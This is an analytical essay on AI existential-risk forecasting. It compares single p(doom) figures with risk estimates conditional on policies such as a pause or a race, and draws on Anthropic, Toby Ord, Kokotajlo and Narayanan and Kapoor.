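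To judge the plan, we would also need to know the risk if Anthropic stopped building frontier models. Suppose the other developers took over its chance of being first. The total risk would then be 0.2% + 60% × 20% = 12.2%, so Anthropic's work would be lowering the risk by 1.2 percentage points. But suppose Anthropic also speeds up the whole industry, and the chance of superintelligence within ten years would be 50% without it. The total risk without Anthropic would then be 10.2%, so its work would be adding 0.8 points, though some of that might only be catastrophe that would otherwise have come after the ten years.

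Hubinger's figure does challenge the company's reasoning here. Anthropic concluded in February that its work passed a cost-benefit test, largely because the risks it had rated were low. It treated its effect on the speed of AI development as a separate caveat that was "inherently difficult to quantify". In the example, that effect can determine whether the company helps or harms, and the 0.8 points it could add are four times the entire risk from present models. Someone who agrees with Hubinger should therefore care more about how Anthropic changes the race than about whether the rating is "low" or "very low".

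### Whether companies should publish a number

Coxon's resignation post gives one argument for publishing. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears them express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, said that employees are generally more concerned the more senior they are. If they are right, the public lacks information that the people running these companies have.

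The companies' silence also leads people to rely on other figures, as Schneider predicted for climate scenarios. Coxon's post has had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Gaydio reports that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. tbreak, a technology site, found no technical forecast from Anthropic that assigned the same probability, so readers had no official figure to compare with one employee's personal estimate.

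The main argument against giving a figure is that nobody can yet support a precise one. METR found weak points even in the case for a verbal rating of an existing model, and a percentage for future systems would rest on much less evidence. Anthropic's policy describes external review of its reports as an experiment, without established organisations or procedures. Outsiders would also find a company's figure hard to check, because the public reports omit some of the evidence.

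Companies also have an incentive to understate the risk. If one developer published a risk estimate of 10% and an equally dangerous rival published 1%, customers and regulators might punish the more candid developer. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. That promise is less exposed to this problem, but the acknowledgement would still be a judgement in words rather than a number, like MIRI's verdicts on its four paths.

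Outside reviewers could give the number instead. Under its policy, Anthropic already asks them to comment on the overall level of risk, and those who see the nearly complete report could estimate the chance of catastrophe if the company follows its plan and if it stops. Both estimates depend on what rivals are doing, which a reviewer of one company mostly can't see. METR's pilot is more promising here because it had access to four companies.

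## Are conditional figures more informative and more honest than one number?

A government choosing between a pause and a race needs to know how much more dangerous the race is. An unconditional estimate doesn't contain that information, so two people who both put p(doom) at 50% could disagree completely about whether a pause is worthwhile. A forecaster who gives the risk under each plan and the probability of each plan does provide it, and anyone can calculate the unconditional estimate from those figures. Nobody can work backwards from the unconditional estimate, because even with only two plans, infinitely many combinations of risks and probabilities average to 50%.

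### What one number can still tell us

An unconditional estimate does limit what its owner can believe about each path. No path can contribute more than the total, so

P(C | A) ≤ P(C) / P(A)

where A is any path and P(A) is its plan weight. The limit is most useful when the estimate is very low. The host of the podcast Doom Debates recalls that a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once they gave their numbers, above 90% for Tegmark and below 0.1% for Ball. If Ball gives unregulated development a weight of at least 10%, he must put the risk on that path below 1%. A high number leaves more open. Someone with a p(doom) of 90% who gives a pause a 5% chance could think that a pause would remove all of the risk or none of it.

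One number also lets people compare AI with other dangers. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed the philosopher Toby Ord about the estimates in his book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He attributes about 10 percentage points of that to unaligned AI and about 3 to engineered pandemics, and he puts all natural risks together at roughly 1 in 10,000. A foundation could conclude from these estimates that AI deserves more attention than asteroids. If it had only one figure for a race and another for a pause, it would also need to know how likely the race and the pause were, unless even the lower figure exceeded the risk from asteroids.

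Deciding whether AI risk is a priority doesn't take a precise estimate. A reader of Richard Hanania's newsletter argues that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, and Ord thinks that even a 1% risk from AI would make it a key global priority. But a larger risk isn't always the better one to work on. If $100 million would cut pandemic risk by one percentage point and AI risk by a tenth of a point, a foundation should spend it on pandemics, even though AI is three times as dangerous on Ord's figures. The foundation would need conditional estimates for both risks to know this.

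Conditional estimates have the opposite weakness when they don't include a probability for each plan. A person who says "75% in a race and 28% under a treaty" hasn't said which they expect. Someone deciding whether to save for a pension has little influence over whether there is a race or a treaty, and mostly wants to know what is likely to happen.

### Responses that a low estimate takes for granted

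Ord writes in *The Precipice* that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and start to take the risks very seriously. Estimates that assumed business as usual would have been substantially higher, he says, but he thought they would mislead readers by overstating the chance of a catastrophe. He compares humanity's position to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects people to remove one before they pull the trigger, and says they might even remove the other if they really try.

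Ord tentatively compares the risk under business as usual to two bullets in a six-chamber revolver, or one in three, which is twice his published estimate. The comparison covers all the dangers together, so it doesn't give a business-as-usual figure for AI. If humanity's response halves every risk equally, his figure for AI without that response would be 20%. If the response reduces only the risk from AI, the figure would be about 27%. Anyone who quotes his 10% as the risk if governments do nothing new may therefore be understating his view by half or more.

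Ord gets his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. Both depend on policy, since a long pause would lower the first and better safety work would lower the second. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says that Ord doesn't seem to define "unaligned AI" precisely, so which disasters the 10% covers is unclear.

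Ord disclosed his assumption, but people can quote "one in six" without it. Most forecasters disclose less. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought a safety restriction on an AI release by 2030 was as likely as not, so the panel's overall risk estimates probably allow for some regulation. Another reader of Hanania's newsletter suspects that some optimistic forecasts also allow for regulation, and points out that citing them as a reason not to regulate would then be invalid.

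A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) uses an asteroid to show that a low probability of catastrophe can depend on efforts to prevent it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would divert it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible idea. The commenter concludes that forecasts of asteroid risk should leave out human action, but doubts that anyone can do this for AI, because people create the danger and companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of business. Conditional estimates avoid this problem by comparing two specified courses of action.

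A falling estimate can mislead in the same way. In a later review of the risks in his book, Ord separates two changes in the climate outlook. One is that people acted, so emissions are lower than they would have been under business as usual. The other is evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than scientists feared, which means the risk was always lower than they thought. Someone who sees only the lower estimate could take the results of climate policy as proof that the policy was unnecessary.

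### Forecasts that change the response

A published forecast can also affect the policies it takes into account. Suppose the risk is 80% in a race and 20% under a pause, and the public's reaction to a respected forecaster makes the chance of a pause equal to the risk the forecaster publishes.

| Published risk | Chance of a pause | Risk that results |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
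| 20% | 20% | 68% |

Only a forecast of 50% comes true. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the alarm leads to action and the forecast looks exaggerated. If they publish 20%, people relax and the forecast is far too low. In all three cases the conditional estimates of 80% and 20% stay correct, because publication changes only the probability of a pause. Conditional estimates would lose this advantage if the forecast also changed how carefully people used the pause.

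The forecaster in the example also has a reason to lie, since the world is safer if they publish 80% than if they publish the accurate 50%. Conditional estimates wouldn't remove the temptation, because a forecaster who wants a pause could exaggerate its benefit by reporting 90% without one and 10% with one.

Plan weights can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose America and China will each sign a treaty only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to sign. If both believe a forecast of 10%, neither signs, but if both believe a forecast of 90%, both do. We can't choose between these forecasts by studying the two governments' intentions, because those intentions depend on which forecast they hear. *AI 2040* gives Plan A a weight of 3–15%, which is useful to a donor but could discourage a negotiator. Both learn more from a statement such as "each would probably sign if it expected the other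 to."

### Probabilities for one's own choices

Some philosophers think that people shouldn't assign probabilities to their own choices. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of someone's decision shouldn't include probabilities for the acts the person is choosing between, and Isaac Levi later defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". For example, a president deciding whether to sign a pause would compare what would happen if she signed with what would happen if she didn't, and the probability that she will sign plays no part in that comparison. We also can't measure that probability by offering her a bet, because the chance to win a million dollars by signing would give her a new reason to sign. Levi also held that if she is already certain she won't sign, signing is no longer an option she can deliberate about.

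Alan Hájek disagrees in his 2016 paper "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction". He holds that people can rationally assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate, and that the problem with the bets shows a weakness in betting as a measure of belief. This seems right as a claim about what people can believe. For example, someone who has broken nine New Year's resolutions has good evidence about whether they will keep a tenth, even while they are making it.

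The president doesn't need to settle this dispute to make her decision. If Spohn and Levi are right, she has no unconditional estimate of the risk while she is deciding, because it would need a plan weight for her own signature. If Hájek is right, she may have one, but it doesn't help her choose. Suppose she thinks she is 10% likely to sign, and the risk is 20% if she does and 80% if she doesn't. Her unconditional estimate is then 74%, but she should still base her decision on the 20% and the 80%.

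Most people who give a p(doom) aren't in her position. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord says that reducing these risks wouldn't be that hard if humanity were playing a "single player game", because it could develop its power more carefully. But if one country holds off, others might run ahead. Humanity as a whole could choose to pause, but an individual voter can only predict whether it will. One LessWrong user put the chance of a pause lasting more than three decades at about 3%, and said that being hit by a bus the next day wouldn't change their estimate.

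Another user partly agreed but replied that the chance would be near zero if buses hit everyone in a similar position. Both can be right. If each of 100,000 campaigners makes a pause 0.0001 percentage points more likely, no single campaigner noticeably changes the forecast, but together they add 10 points. An individual campaigner can therefore treat the plan weight as an ordinary prediction, but the organisers shouldn't, because it already includes a guess about how hard their own members will work.

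The objection applies most strongly to a few powerful people. According to a LessWrong commenter, Kokotajlo has said that replacing the chief executive of one AI company could move his p(doom) by ten percentage points or more. A chief executive who won't slow down because an industry-wide pause is unlikely is partly predicting their own behaviour. They should estimate the risk for each thing their company could do, and use plan weights only for the companies and governments they don't control.

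### How people can misuse conditional estimates

When a forecaster gives several figures, other people can choose which one to quote. Kokotajlo's figures range from a 15% risk of total catastrophe under Plan A to a 90% risk of takeover in a race. An AI company could truthfully report that even Kokotajlo thinks the risk is 15% with good policy, and a campaigner could truthfully report his 90% figure. His overall estimate appears to be about 70%. When he gives only one number, nobody can quote his figures selectively, although an interviewer can still choose which forecaster to ask.

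The choice of policies to estimate also affects which options readers consider. In Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have long worked on environmental risks say that new dangers usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the useful responses are less sweeping than either side supposes. They attribute the Hugging Face incident to ordinary causes, including a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. A table that compares a race, a treaty and a permanent halt leaves out measures such as securing test environments better, so readers might conclude that they can choose only among enormous changes.

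Forecasters can also be selective about which outcome they estimate. A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. If a forecaster estimates only the risk of extinction, a policy that prevents an AI-triggered nuclear war will appear to achieve nothing.

Listeners often drop the condition when they repeat a figure. Even in a careful explainer, Hamamoto at first gave Lifland's 42% without saying that it assumed Plan A. Newspaper readers will presumably drop conditions more often. Single numbers can be misread too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a number about a thousand times smaller. If people disagree this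 much about what 15% means, more percentages won't help them unless someone explains what each is for.

Several guesses can also look more rigorous than one. A table with five plans needs five risk estimates and four independent plan weights, or nine guesses. The weights add up to 100% and the average is given to a decimal place, but the forecaster has no more evidence than before. No one will be able to check most of the rows. Readers may also attribute a difference in risk between two plans to the plans themselves when it comes from the kinds of world that would adopt each one.

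Grossi (2025) argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of doom. In decision theory, option uncertainty usually means not knowing what would follow from an option, and state-space uncertainty means not knowing whether one has listed all the possibilities. Conditional estimates don't remove either. Naming a plan doesn't tell us what it would lead to, and the list of plans may omit the one the world ends up following. A forecaster can at least acknowledge that the list may be incomplete by adding an "other" category with its own weight, as *AI 2040* does.

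None of this is a reason to hide the figures. Publishing the whole set, with weights and an overall estimate, makes selective quotation easy to expose, but many people who see the quotation will never see the full set. In a television interview, where the audience may remember only one number, it is probably safest to give the overall estimate first and then say how much the speaker's preferred policy would change it.

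### Does the case against p(doom) apply to comparisons?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide public policy. They reposted the essay in October 2026 and added that today's estimates are no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and they write in the essay that forecasts of existential risk may help companies and other private decision-makers.

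They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that there are only three ways to justify a probability. An insurer relies on a reference class, a set of similar past events such as accidents among drivers in the same city, but there are no past cases of superintelligence. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero, at least a hundred times lower.

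A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is equally good but never goes below 1%. The second may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But the two differ on only about 1% of events, and even there their expected scores are nearly the same. Telling them apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

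Most of this applies to differences in risk as well as to levels of risk. Nobody has observed a superintelligence race or a pause that averted a takeover, and we have no theory for calculating how many percentage points of risk a pause removes. If all of a forecaster's figures are ten times too high, true risks of 0.5% in a race and 0.1% under a pause become 5% and 1%. The forecaster then estimates that a pause removes 4 points of risk when it actually removes 0.4. Selection may also be a bigger problem for differences, because people who estimate the effect of a pause often already support or oppose one.

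Some of these errors don't change how the policies rank. In the example, the pause is still safer after the tenfold exaggeration, and Lifland is far more confident that Plan A beats Plan D than in either figure. Other errors hide the ranking. The forecaster who never goes below 1% would report 1% for both policies and miss a fivefold difference.

A conditional estimate also includes some questions that have reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who in 2015 could compare a Greek exit from the eurozone with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Forecasters could use past failed negotiations and withdrawals to estimate whether an AI treaty would collapse, but they would have nothing comparable for estimating whether a misaligned system would take over afterwards. The objection about missing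 reference classes is therefore weaker for the part of an estimate that concerns governments than for the part that concerns superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rank two courses of action when they write that policies restricting AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident of this either. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to argue for the claim in a later essay, and they could do so without numbers, for example by describing how a restriction might backfire. But then their opponents can also argue without numbers that a pause gives researchers time to find and fix dangerous faults. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That may justify rejecting a pause until there is better evidence, but it isn't evidence that a pause would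 be more dangerous.

However, a ranking is often not enough to decide on a policy with serious drawbacks. Suppose a government would accept a pause only if it removed at least one percentage point of risk. A pause that halves the risk meets that threshold if the starting risk is 10% but not if it is 0.01%, although it ranks first in both cases. The objection is strongest here, because the decision depends on a level of risk that nobody can justify to a sceptic. Governments can avoid this problem for measures with smaller drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. MIRI similarly argues that an off switch for AI would also be useful against terrorism. Deciding for or against a pause still requires a judgement about how large the risk is.

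### Giving or refusing a bottom line

Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, declined to answer when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports that he said he had little confidence in any answer he could give, and that routinely asking people to improvise such figures makes the figures seem more important than they are. His reasons would apply even more strongly to improvising a whole table of conditional figures.

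A commenter under the same post thinks it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. In their own work, though, they mostly use conditional estimates, and they consider forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive more relevant to decisions than the overall probability of takeover. The main argument for a bottom line is candour. A researcher who talks for an hour about takeover without indicating how likely it is leaves the audience to guess whether they mean 2% or 80%, and a cheerful manner may lead people to guess far too low.

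Nanda declined one request for an estimate, but could still publish a considered one elsewhere. Someone who asks the public to support a costly policy would find it harder to defend never giving one. But *In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that sharing estimates can create pressure to conform, because people who can easily see which beliefs are normal in their circle may become unwilling to hold or share different ones. That pressure would probably affect conditional estimates too, if they became popular enough.

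Speakers who distrust precise numbers can give a range. The post about Yudkowsky recommends ranges over words such as "probably", which people use differently. Conditional ranges can mislead, though. Someone might put the risk in a race anywhere from 10% to 90% and believe that a pause would halve it, whatever it is. If they report 10–90% for the race and 5–45% for the pause, the ranges overlap, and a listener could conclude that they aren't sure a pause would help. "I don't know how dangerous a race would be, but I think a pause would halve the risk" is shorter and expresses what they believe.
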